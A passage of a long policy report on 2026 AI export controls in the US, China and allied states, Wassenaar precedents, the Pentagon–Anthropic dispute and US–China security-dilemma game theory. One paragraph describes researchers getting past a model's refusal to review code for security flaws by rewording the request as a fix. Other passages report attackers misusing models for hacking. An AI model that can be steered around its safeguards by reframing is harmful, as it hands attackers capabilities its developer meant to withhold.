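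The October proposal is much milder than the strictest of these options. It would exempt technology that is already public, including open weights. For the first release of a restricted model, a developer could use an automatic procedure that allows the export once it is registered, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

However, an American developer needs no licence to publish its weights. Under the Chinese procedure, officials would learn of each major release, and they could later make the procedure less automatic without creating a new system. Thorbecke argues similarly in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is letting models leave the country while showing that it can stop them. If it did, the bank in Jakarta that downloaded a Chinese model would keep its copy but might not get the next version.

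Developers became more cautious in the autumn. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models before release, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen flagship. The proposed export ban may have influenced these decisions, since a developer can't be sure that it wouldn't cover a general model that is good at writing exploits. But Alibaba had already kept a top model private in the spring, apparently for business reasons. According to ChinaTalk, companies also have an incentive to publish large models before the new rules take effect, because they can avoid the rules by doing so.

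### Beijing's case against American controls and for its own

When BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security and obstructing trade between China and third countries. The ministry's statement, in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. restrictions on AI exports* (2025), also objected to the rule's extraterritorial reach. China presents its own approach as more generous. It promises to ease technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body it has promoted, and to help developing countries build AI systems.

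The Commerce Ministry justifies its new limits mainly by citing the risk of misuse. Its spokesperson said that non-state actors could use AI-generated malicious code against critical infrastructure, and that the controls would help keep AI under human control. The American government's reasoning in June was similar, and some evidence supports it. Ding and Anderson cite the security company CrowdStrike's finding that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

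Preventing misuse doesn't explain every item on the proposed list, which also restricts design technology for AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips, and translation software for China's minority languages. Ryan Etzcorn of Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that Beijing was targeting industries where China holds a growing edge. *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a commentary in Hong Kong's HK01, welcomes the controls as bargaining power against the United States. China officially regards protecting valuable technology as part of national security, so the ministry would see no conflict between preventing misuse and protecting China's edge.

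The proposal is harder to reconcile with Beijing's complaints about Washington. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) calls export controls a sovereign right that some countries use reasonably and others abuse. The ministry says it followed international practice, and its compute threshold does match the one in the American rule it had condemned. China's criticism of extraterritorial controls also became much weaker after the rare-earth announcement of October 2025. Its claim is stronger on remote use, because the proposal would let foreign customers use even China's best model online.

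### The two systems compared

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No list entry since November 2026; BIS can act by letter | Registration now; licences proposed for the largest and top-ranked models |
| Remote use | Licence required for two models in June 2026, on disputed authority | Outside the proposed controls |
| People | Limits on showing technology to foreigners and on whom Americans may support | Reported bans on leaving the country |
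| Companies | Entity List; review of foreign purchases | Export control list; review of foreign purchases, including Manus |

China has recently been more open than the United States about its rules on model weights. It published numerical thresholds and allowed a month for comment, and the ministry says it consulted major companies beforehand, according to ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). By contrast, The National Law Review notes that Lutnick's letters to Anthropic never appeared in the Federal Register. Chinese officials have been much less open about people and companies. They published only a brief order on Manus, and reports of exit bans and private meetings with developers came from the press.

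In China, a company can challenge a catalogue decision by asking for an administrative review or by suing. It can challenge a refusal under the Export Control Law only through an administrative review, whose result is final. Security review decisions under the foreign investment law are also final, so Meta could negotiate over how to unwind the Manus deal but could not appeal the order in a Chinese court.

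American export law offers an internal appeal against a refused licence but very limited access to the courts. It also largely shields a president's decision to block a foreign purchase from court review. Companies can sometimes challenge the government in court on other grounds. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked parts of the government's separate action against Anthropic, which had included an order for federal agencies to stop using its technology. The ruling took about a month, which is quick for a court but longer than Fable 5 was offline.

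## Allied governments: joint controls and dependence on American models

America's allies could help control frontier AI by adopting the same rules, so that a customer refused in one country can't buy in another. But most allies have no frontier developer to control. They deal with American export controls mainly as customers, and in June 2026 their companies and hospitals lost access to Fable 5 overnight.

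### One list and 42 governments

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the main forum for agreeing controls on dual-use goods. It began work in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, a Cold War group of 17 countries that had coordinated their controls against the Eastern bloc. The Arrangement's website lists 42 members, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, India, Russia and every EU country except Cyprus. China is not a member.

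The members normally meet in Vienna each December and decide by consensus what goes on a munitions list and a dual-use list. Each government then writes the entries into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. If France refuses to license the sale of a listed laser to a company in a non-member country, it may have to report the refusal to the other members, but Germany can still approve the same sale.

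Consensus gives every member a veto. In January 2024 the European Commission cited reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The trade journal WorldECR (2024) notes that Russia would not vote for its own removal, so the other members can't easily expel it. A proposal to list AI models would also require American officials to tell Russian officials which capabilities worried them, but the US government has classified its threshold for cyber capabilities.

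The process would be slow even without Russia. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) describes a March deadline for the American government to submit proposals for that year's negotiations. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. On the same calendar, a government that wanted to list such models would have to wait until March 2027 to propose it and until December 2027 for a decision, 20 months after the announcement. Open models lagged the frontier on cyber tasks by only four to seven months in 2026. Most of them come from China, which would have no duty to apply the new entry.

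The arrangement is still useful for older technologies and as a place to talk. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, points out that members used the arrangement to discuss controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing before individual states and the EU adopted them.

### Controls without Russia

Some governments have begun to adopt export controls parallel to the American ones. In September 2024 BIS created a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls on certain emerging technologies, according to an analysis republished by CFISS, a Bangladeshi research foundation. A country that matches the American controls can then import the listed items more easily in return for restricting its own exporters.

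The EU needed a legal workaround because the Commission can add an item to the common EU list only if the member states have made an international commitment to control it. In May 2025 the member states made such commitments themselves, outside the Wassenaar consensus, and the Commission put the items in a new "500 series", which includes quantum computers and very powerful chips. The member states made further commitments on 15 April 2026, and the resulting entries took effect on 20 November. Those seven months were fast by Wassenaar standards but still long enough for open models to catch up.

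The 2026 update mainly extends controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. The EU already controlled chips with a TPP of at least 6,000. It now controls data-centre chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 6,000 as well, if their performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with advanced processes. A chip with a TPP of 3,000 and an area of 500 square millimetres has a density of 6 and needs a licence. If the area were 600 square millimetres, the density would be 5 and the chip would not be on the list. The density threshold makes it harder to avoid the control by buying many small, efficient chips instead of a few large ones.

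Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) predicts that Norway will copy the new entries. Joint controls by a small group of countries suit chipmaking equipment, since a few allied countries make nearly all the advanced machines. They would add less for closed frontier models, which the United States can already restrict alone.

### The precedent of intrusion software

Wassenaar members have already tried to control hacking tools. During the Arab Spring it emerged that repressive governments were using Western surveillance software to spy on dissidents. In December 2013 Britain and France persuaded the other members to control the trade in such software.

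The members defined "intrusion software" as software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and also either extracts data or changes how a program runs so that it follows outside instructions. They controlled the technology for developing this software and the products used to operate it, but not the software itself. The controlled products included the toolkits that the Italian company Hacking Team sold to police forces.

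Defenders objected most strongly to the control on technology. Suppose a researcher in Berlin finds a flaw in an American company's browser and sends the company a short program that demonstrates it. The program could count as technology for developing intrusion software, so the researcher might need an export licence to warn the company. Security firms also complained that the definition covered ordinary products that modify a running system to protect it. According to Just Security, the difficulty was writing a rule that covered spyware such as FinFisher but not vulnerability information or automatic updates.

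In May 2015, BIS proposed a rule that was broader than the Wassenaar text and had no exception for security research. Under BIS's interpretation, a researcher might have needed a licence even to share an exploit with a foreign colleague in the same office. WorldECR's *Cyber surveillance* (2018) describes a very large number of critical comments. BIS withdrew the proposal, and in 2016 the United States asked the other Wassenaar members to change the entry. They refused that year but agreed to several changes in December 2017.

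The revised entry covers software specially designed for the "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of any software designed to operate or communicate with it. It excludes updates that a system's owner has authorised. Most importantly, the control on technology no longer applies to disclosing vulnerabilities or responding to cyber incidents, so the researcher in Berlin can send her program without a licence. To deter dishonest use of these exemptions, the members added a note that governments can still check whether exporters comply. Hinck thought the definition might still be too broad for security tools with other uses. BIS did not list the technology until 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

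A general-purpose model that can write exploits is probably outside the revised entry, because nobody specially designed it to control intrusion software. A spyware company's own model, trained to run its toolkit, might be inside. An entry covering any model that can find and exploit flaws would repeat the mistake of 2013, because almost every good coding model has some of this ability. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes how Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model refused to review code for security problems but did much the same work when they asked it to fix the code, so it is hard to judge a request's purpose from its wording.

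The 2017 exemptions are a better guide for AI because they protect defensive exchanges directly. Katie Moussouris, who advised the American delegation on them, was one of the experts who criticised the June 2026 order. But she and her colleagues needed four years to correct the 2013 text, and an entry for AI models could be obsolete before a similar correction was made.

### What EU and UK law can reach

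The European Union's dual-use regulation, 2021/821, requires export licences for items on a common list, Annex I. The list covers advanced chips and some hacking software, but neither the 2025 nor the 2026 update added an entry for the weights of general-purpose models. A developer in Paris therefore doesn't need a licence under Annex I to send the weights of a closed model to a company in Brazil.

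French authorities could still require a licence if the weights might be used for weapons of mass destruction, or for military purposes in a country under an arms embargo. A developer that knows of such a use has to tell them. If it only suspects one, whether it needs a licence depends on where it is based. According to the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), Italy, Finland, Ireland and Sweden are among the countries that require a licence on suspicion alone, while France, Germany and the Netherlands are among those that don't.

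France could also put frontier weights on a national control list for reasons of public security. Other member states could then also require licences to export them, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains. This would be much quicker than waiting for Wassenaar, but a developer might move to a member state that had not followed France.

These powers do not cover published weights, because EU law, like the EAR, exempts technology in the public domain. It is less clear whether they cover remote use. The regulation's definition of an export includes making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU. Offering weights for download to selected foreign customers fits this definition well, but a customer who only sends prompts to a model never receives its weights. The regulation also depends mainly on where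 an item goes, so it has no general equivalent of the American rule that treats sharing technology with a Canadian student in Boston as an export to Canada.

The UK's dual-use list, according to the UK government (2025), is still based on the older EU regulation, 428/2009, which Britain kept after Brexit. It appears to have no counterpart to the American entry for model weights. British officials can restrict unlisted items for weapons programmes and some military uses, and since 2022 the military controls have covered China. Parliament has also given ministers power to add items to the list without agreement from the EU or the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. However, neither the EU nor the UK can use export law to make an American company keep its model available.

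### The shutdown seen from abroad

*The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5, and that the British member of parliament Al Carns complained about hospitals, companies and researchers suddenly losing access. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, described the cut-off as a wake-up call. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the order, called it a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal.

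The G7 summit opened in Evian, France, the same day. President Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but described their response as "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He warned that if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off ...", it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them, The National Law Review reports. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

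European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was milder. She praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly and argued that it was in both sides' interest for Europe to use the best ones.

Accounts differ on how directly the leaders discussed the order. Macron said he had pleaded forcefully for access, whereas RUSI writes that the leaders did not discuss the order and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive. They did consider a "trusted partners" scheme, which Stargardter describes in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* as a way for foreign countries or companies to use advanced American models for cyber defence.

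On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, but the organisations on its list were American, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Some European organisations had particular reason to be disappointed, because on 2 June, ten days before the order, Anthropic had announced wider access to Mythos, which RUSI saw as an attempt to make amends with them.

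In the second half of July, after Commerce had lifted all its licence requirements, The National Law Review reported that Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions. An allied cyber agency could therefore use Fable 5 but not Mythos 5, the version best suited to searching its networks for flaws. The agency also had no licence refusal to appeal, because the law no longer required a licence.

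### How much independence sovereign AI buys

European governments had started trying to reduce their dependence before the shutdown. On 3 June the European Commission proposed a Technological Sovereignty Package, including a law meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission estimates that the package needs €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment over a decade, or about $49 billion a year, for chips, data centres, cloud services and AI. It has not confirmed where the money will come from. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the largest AI infrastructure companies' spending at roughly $725 billion in 2026, about 15 times the package's annual amount.

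Critics also doubt that the package would change what governments buy. Nolan reports that only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who founded an industry group for European technology, called the package "very feeble".

Several other countries have their own programmes. In Britain, an industry coalition including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering frontier capability without the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser present Fugu Ultra and a new model from Rio de Janeiro's city government as responses to the June order. Rio built its model on Alibaba's Qwen and published it within two days of the shutdown, so, as with GLM-5.2, only the marketing can have been a response.

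South Korea has taken a stricter view of what counts as sovereign. It reportedly removed the internet company Naver from its national model programme for using pre-trained components that were not independent. Many other programmes would fail this test. According to The National Law Review, more than a third of the sovereign projects built on open models use American ones, and every credible programme still depends on Nvidia hardware.

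How much this dependence matters varies with what a foreign government can actually cut off:

| What an allied hospital uses | What a foreign government could stop |
|---|---|
| Closed American model, through the developer's service | All use, within hours |
| American open model on its own computers | Future versions, but not the copy it has |
| Chinese open model on its own computers | Future versions, but not the copy it has |
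| European model on American chips in Europe | New chips and spare parts, but not the model itself |

A hospital that wants protection from a sudden shutdown can therefore get most of it by keeping a downloaded model as a backup, without a European frontier model. A country that wants to influence how frontier models behave, or to get the best hacking tools as soon as Washington does, needs much more than a backup. The Oxford professor Sandra Wachter told Nolan that Europe should focus on smaller, more efficient models and on alliances with like-minded countries, and doubted whether closing a gap of a few percentage points was worth the cost. Her argument is convincing for hospital paperwork but weaker for cyber defence, where a few months' lead can decide who finds a flaw first.

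Legal promises from suppliers offer less protection. According to RUSI, Microsoft has committed to going to court if a government orders it to suspend its European services. But in June, Anthropic had to comply with an order within hours, long before a court could have ruled. Running the software locally is a better safeguard. In October, Palantir said that neither it nor the American government could switch off the system it supplies to NATO. The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026) reports that Germany and France have still declined to adopt the system for their own forces.

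### Promoting American AI while keeping the power to cut it off

The American government also wants its allies to buy more American AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create an export programme for complete packages of chips, data systems, models and applications, with help from federal lenders. The programme was meant to spread American technology and standards and make other countries less dependent on America's rivals. The packages have to comply with export controls, so a foreign government that buys one accepts the risk that Washington will later restrict part of it.

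Pax Silica is an American-led alliance on chip supply chains. Its members include Japan, South Korea, the UK and Israel, and India joined in February 2026. Nolan describes it as an attempt to lock allies into American AI infrastructure.

Promoting exports and controlling them can support each other. Officials are more likely to approve the sale of powerful models abroad if they can stop a customer from passing access to an adversary. The prospect of better access also gives allies a reason to adopt similar controls. BIS's 2024 licence exception creates the same incentive for quantum computers. An ally that shares its security agencies' findings with Washington may also want assurance that Russian intelligence can't use the same model.

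But this works only if allies can expect better treatment than adversaries, and the June order required a licence for a bank in Toronto just as it did for one in Moscow. The January 2025 rule on weights had favoured companies from a list of allied countries. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might give the United States more leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend on it less later. Macron made the same argument from the customer's side when he warned that nobody would buy AI that could stop at any moment.

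Macron's warning probably overstates how quickly customers will leave. Suppose a software company in Lyon saves 100 hours of work a week with the best American model and 80 with one it can run itself. If the American model is unavailable for three weeks a year, the company still saves 49 × 100 = 4,900 hours with it, compared with 52 × 80 = 4,160 with the local one. The American model would have to be unavailable for more than ten weeks a year before the local one saved more. Using the American model and keeping the local one as a backup would save the most, at 5,140 hours.

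This suggests that the June order will hurt American companies more through lost exclusivity than through lost subscriptions. Customers will keep buying the best model but design their systems so that they can replace it. Governments have more reason to stop using American models altogether, because losing a hospital's or power grid's defences for three weeks is dangerous even if they work for the rest of the year.

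Washington could reduce the damage by promising named allied institutions a notice period or a standing exemption from emergency orders, while keeping its power to act against adversaries. But each exempt institution would be another place where an adversary could obtain access, as American officials feared when they suspected one of Anthropic's South Korean partners of having ties to China.

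## Frontier models in defence planning and state rivalry

The June order makes more sense to people who expect frontier models to matter in a war. Defence planners in Washington and Beijing want their own forces to get the best models quickly and the other side to get them late or never.

Governments want advanced AI for their own armed forces and want to keep it from their rivals. These aims conflict because armed forces now buy much of their AI from companies that also sell to banks and students. An American developer that sells worldwide earns more money to build its next model, which the Pentagon can then buy. But worldwide sales also give a rival's officers more ways to use the current model and to study its weaknesses.

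### How the Pentagon buys and uses models

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In December it opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial chatbots to its roughly three million staff, starting with Google's Gemini. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said staff could use the site for research, formatting documents and analysing video.

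His *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (January 2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department, is more ambitious. It sets up projects on drone swarms, AI agents that help with everything from planning a campaign to striking a target, and turning intelligence into new weapons within hours. Officials must make the newest models available within 30 days of public release and treat that speed as a main criterion when buying. They also have 180 days to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. The strategy states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably do what people intend.

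The 30-day target is sensible given how short leads are. If an American model is six months ahead of the best open one, a force that fields it within a month has a five-month advantage. If testing and paperwork take nine months, a rival can download an equally good model three months before American soldiers can use theirs. But 30 days is not long to learn how a model behaves when an enemy is trying to deceive it, which matters far more for an agent that helps to choose targets than for a chatbot that formats memos.

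Pentagon policy does not ban autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires that they be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and protect soldiers' skills as AI spreads, but neither had passed.

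### What Chinese military sources say

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes less about its purchases, so outsiders rely on policy papers, research articles and tenders. China's 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, said that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. The term covers much more than language models, including autonomous vehicles and software that helps commanders decide faster.

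In a 2024 paper, researchers from institutions including the PLA's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a model for military questions. They built it by training a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the researchers already had the weights. Reuters reported in 2025 that a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek.

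This evidence shows that the PLA is interested in such models, but it doesn't show what Chinese units can do in combat, since tenders list what an office hopes to buy and ChatBIT was small even for its time. Still, the PLA appears to be taking the Pentagon's approach of adapting models that civilian companies have already paid to develop.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's wish for unrestricted models led to a confrontation with Anthropic, one of its suppliers. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

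Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a public statement on 26 February 2026 that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets without a human. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, which can assemble a detailed picture of someone's life from data the government may legally buy. The Pentagon said it did not want to use AI for such weapons or surveillance. It objected that the law and the military chain of command should decide how to use a tool, without a private company's permission.

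Hegseth had given Anthropic until the afternoon of 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. He threatened that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies. Amodei pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth also announced the designation. That evening OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work, which allowed all lawful purposes but cited existing law and policy on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Both companies claimed to have similar limits, which suggests that the main disagreement was over who would enforce them.

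The Pentagon issued its designations under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked Trump's directive and one of the designations. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case.

Lin ruled in August that the designation before her was unlawful. She found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, and had no clear reason to believe the company would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

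On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for it. Anthropic says it builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from performing certain tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might manipulate the model's design to stop it performing functions the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

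Both rulings can stand because the laws define the risk differently. The law in the San Francisco case concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who may manipulate a product to disrupt its use. The Washington majority said it did not dispute Lin's conclusions.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Formosa Deportiva, she did not think the law covered a contractor that was open about its restrictions and enforced them honestly. That seems the better reading of a law about sabotage, because sabotage works only if the buyer does not know about it. A buyer who knows about a restriction can choose another product. The majority's worry is more convincing for a model that the supplier can change after the sale. The Pentagon could deal with that by keeping a fixed copy on its own computers and testing each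 update before using it.

The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bars contractors from using it in their Pentagon work. It does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Press Rundown reports that the court delayed the ruling's effect, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

### Too restrictive in February, too open in June

Within four months, two departments treated the same company as a security problem for almost opposite reasons:

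| | Defense Department, February 2026 | Commerce Department, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Anthropic limits what the military may do with Claude | Anthropic lets foreigners use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Feared result | The model refuses a task during an operation | A hostile intelligence service gets a hacking tool |
| Measure | Excluding the company as a supplier | Requiring a licence for foreign users |

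These positions are consistent if the government wants to decide for itself who uses a frontier model and for what. A missile manufacturer already works under such limits, since it cannot choose the Pentagon's targets or sell to whichever foreign army it likes. But a missile manufacturer has few other customers, while a developer of general-purpose models has millions, and some of them, especially abroad, may trust it more if it can refuse its own government.

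The measures also work against each other. Excluding Anthropic leaves the Pentagon with fewer suppliers of frontier models, which makes it harder to adopt them quickly. The export order reduced Anthropic's foreign income and temporarily prevented some of its researchers from using the company's models.

### The security dilemma

China is likely to see American efforts to adopt models and deny them to others as one policy. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) explains why this is dangerous. A state that arms to protect itself can make its neighbours less secure. If they arm in response, all of them may end up poorer and in more danger, even if none wanted to attack.

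Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether a state can tell its rival's defensive weapons from offensive ones. The dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and the two kinds of weapon look the same.

Frontier models are hard to classify as offensive or defensive. When American institutions use Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own networks, an analyst in Beijing sees more than 100 organisations with a tool that finds flaws in software China also uses. The analyst cannot tell how many of those flaws the NSA will keep for its own operations. A Chinese programme to find and repair flaws would look just as threatening to Washington.

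Whether attackers have the advantage depends mainly on how fast defenders repair their systems. Faster repairs therefore reduce both the damage from attacks and the security dilemma, because each side has less to fear from the other's models.

### A game of restraint and racing

A simple game shows how much depends on what each side expects. Suppose two states each choose between restraint, such as a limit on the largest training runs, and racing. One state's payoffs are:

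| Its own choice | The other side restrains | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both states face the same payoffs. Mutual restraint is best for both, since racing costs money and increases the risk of accidents. The worst result for either is to restrain while the other races.

If *q* is the probability that the other side restrains, restraint is worth 4*q* on average and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Restraint is therefore better when

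4*q* > 2 + *q*, or *q* > 2/3.

At *q* = 60%, a state that would prefer mutual restraint still races, because racing is worth 2.6 and restraint only 2.4. If its rival reasons the same way, both race and get 2 each instead of the 4 each would get from mutual restraint, even if neither is aggressive. Jervis discussed this kind of situation using Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each leave to chase a hare.

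Verification changes the payoffs. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat early with probability *d*, and that the honest side then starts racing in time for both to get 2. Restraint against a racer is now worth 2*d* on average instead of 0, and racing against a restrained rival is worth 3 − *d* instead of 3. Restraint is better when

*q* > 2(1 − *d*) / (3 − *d*).

If inspectors catch half of all cheating, the required probability that the rival will comply falls from 67% to 40%. If they catch 80%, it falls to about 18%, so a state could hold back even if it thought its rival would probably cheat.

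The result is very different if racing alone is the best outcome, worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then better whether the other side holds back (5 against 4) or races (2 against 0). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has reason to race even if it is certain that the other will not. Trust alone cannot fix this, but verification can, because it lowers the average value of cheating to 5 − 3*d*.

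| Chance of catching a cheat early | Trust needed if racing alone pays 3 | Trust needed if racing alone pays 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | No amount is enough |
| 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 80% | 18% | 22% |

"Trust needed" is the probability of the other side's restraint above which a side does better by showing restraint too. In the harder game, restraint can make sense only if inspectors catch more than a third of cheats. If they catch half, the harder game requires as much trust as the easier one does without inspections. A false alarm could also turn mutual restraint into a race.

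Trump described the harder game on 20 November when he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using "SI" for "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI. A president who believes this has little reason to hold back without good inspections. Someone who thinks AI will spread through the economy gradually, with no final winner, would choose numbers closer to those in the first table.

The largest training runs are probably the easiest activity to verify. A run of 10^26 operations in 100 days would need about 29,000 H100s, which would draw roughly 40 megawatts. Inspectors could look for such a site and ask what it was used for, but they would be very unlikely to notice a small team that spent less than an hour fine-tuning an open model to attack power stations. A treaty could therefore slow the development of stronger models more reliably than it could prevent the military use of existing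 ones.

### Denial to preserve a lead

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended denial on 20 November, telling CNBC that the United States was ahead and "must stay ahead" because the best protection against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. On this view, chip controls, limits on distillation and restrictions on access give American defenders more time. Amodei made a more hopeful version of the argument in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), suggesting that a coalition of democracies could use a lead to strengthen its defences, then offer other countries the benefits of AI if they stopped competing with the coalition.

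Bessent overstated the threat when he said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, because Anthropic had reported that Chinese state-sponsored attackers used Claude. But his argument for staying ahead does not depend on that claim, since a stronger defensive model is useful no matter who built the attacker's tool.

The best argument against denial is that it does not end the contest. A state that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to build its own supplies, and to steal, sabotage or attack before the gap grows. Bessent noted a "paucity" of Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 as China develops its own chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He thinks those chips are many years behind. If he is right, denial still gains time, but that time is valuable only if the government uses it for repairs, better safeguards or an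 agreement.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if a state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project. Rivals might start with espionage and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and go on to physical attacks on data centres or power supplies. States expecting this response would not make the bid, a situation the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

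The three think this is roughly the situation already, because data centres are large and vulnerable. They want governments to make it more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate and by building data centres away from cities. They also recommend keeping advanced chips and weights from terrorists and other rogue actors, so their strategy includes export controls.

Sabotage works like verification in the game because it lowers the value of racing alone. If racing alone is worth 5 and sabotage reduces that to 2, a threat of sabotage with more than a one-in-three chance of success makes racing alone worth less than mutual restraint.

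The main difficulty is carrying out the threat. Suppose sabotage would work 80% of the time and raise the attacker's payoff from 0 to 2, a gain of 1.6 on average. Suppose it also has a probability *w* of starting a war, which is worth −20. The attack is worth ordering only if

1.6(1 − *w*) − 20*w* > 0,

which means that *w* must be below about 7.4%. A government that thinks the chance of war is 10% would probably not attack, and its rival may guess this. Nuclear deterrence is more credible because a country under nuclear attack has much less left to lose by retaliating.

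Governments would also have to recognise a rival's bid for dominance. A nuclear launch is hard to miss, but a large training run could produce a commercial product or a weapon, and a failed run could be the result of sabotage or a programming error. Defensive security measures could also undermine the balance. A developer that protects its weights against the most capable state hackers, as RAND recommends, also makes its training runs harder to sabotage, so a rival could interpret the added security as preparation for a race.

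### Negotiated limits

Negotiation could give both sides the payoff of 4 from mutual restraint without anyone attacking a data centre. A modest agreement might only require each side to notify the other of accidents or to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. A more ambitious one would limit training runs and let inspectors check large data centres.

The strongest objection to a US-China agreement on limits is about enforcement. Each country would have to let the other's inspectors near its most valuable laboratories, and an inspection thorough enough to detect cheating might also reveal methods worth copying. The trailing state may suspect that a limit is meant to keep it behind, while the leader may worry that its rival will catch up secretly. An agreement would also not restrict open models that people have already downloaded.

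These are good reasons to start with limits that are easy to check or that both sides would want to keep anyway. They are weaker reasons not to negotiate, because denial and deterrence also depend on knowing what the other side is doing. Governments can combine these approaches. By late 2026, the United States was restricting China's access to chips while discussing AI risks with it.

### The US–China dialogue

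In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum on the May 2026 summit, an American contributor saw real Chinese interest in shared practices on misuse, cyber escalation and crisis communication. The contributor also expected Beijing to speed up the use of AI agents while writing rules for them.

US and Chinese economic teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, set up an AI dialogue and held its first session. The agreement became public during Xi's state visit later that week. It also provides for a channel for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents.

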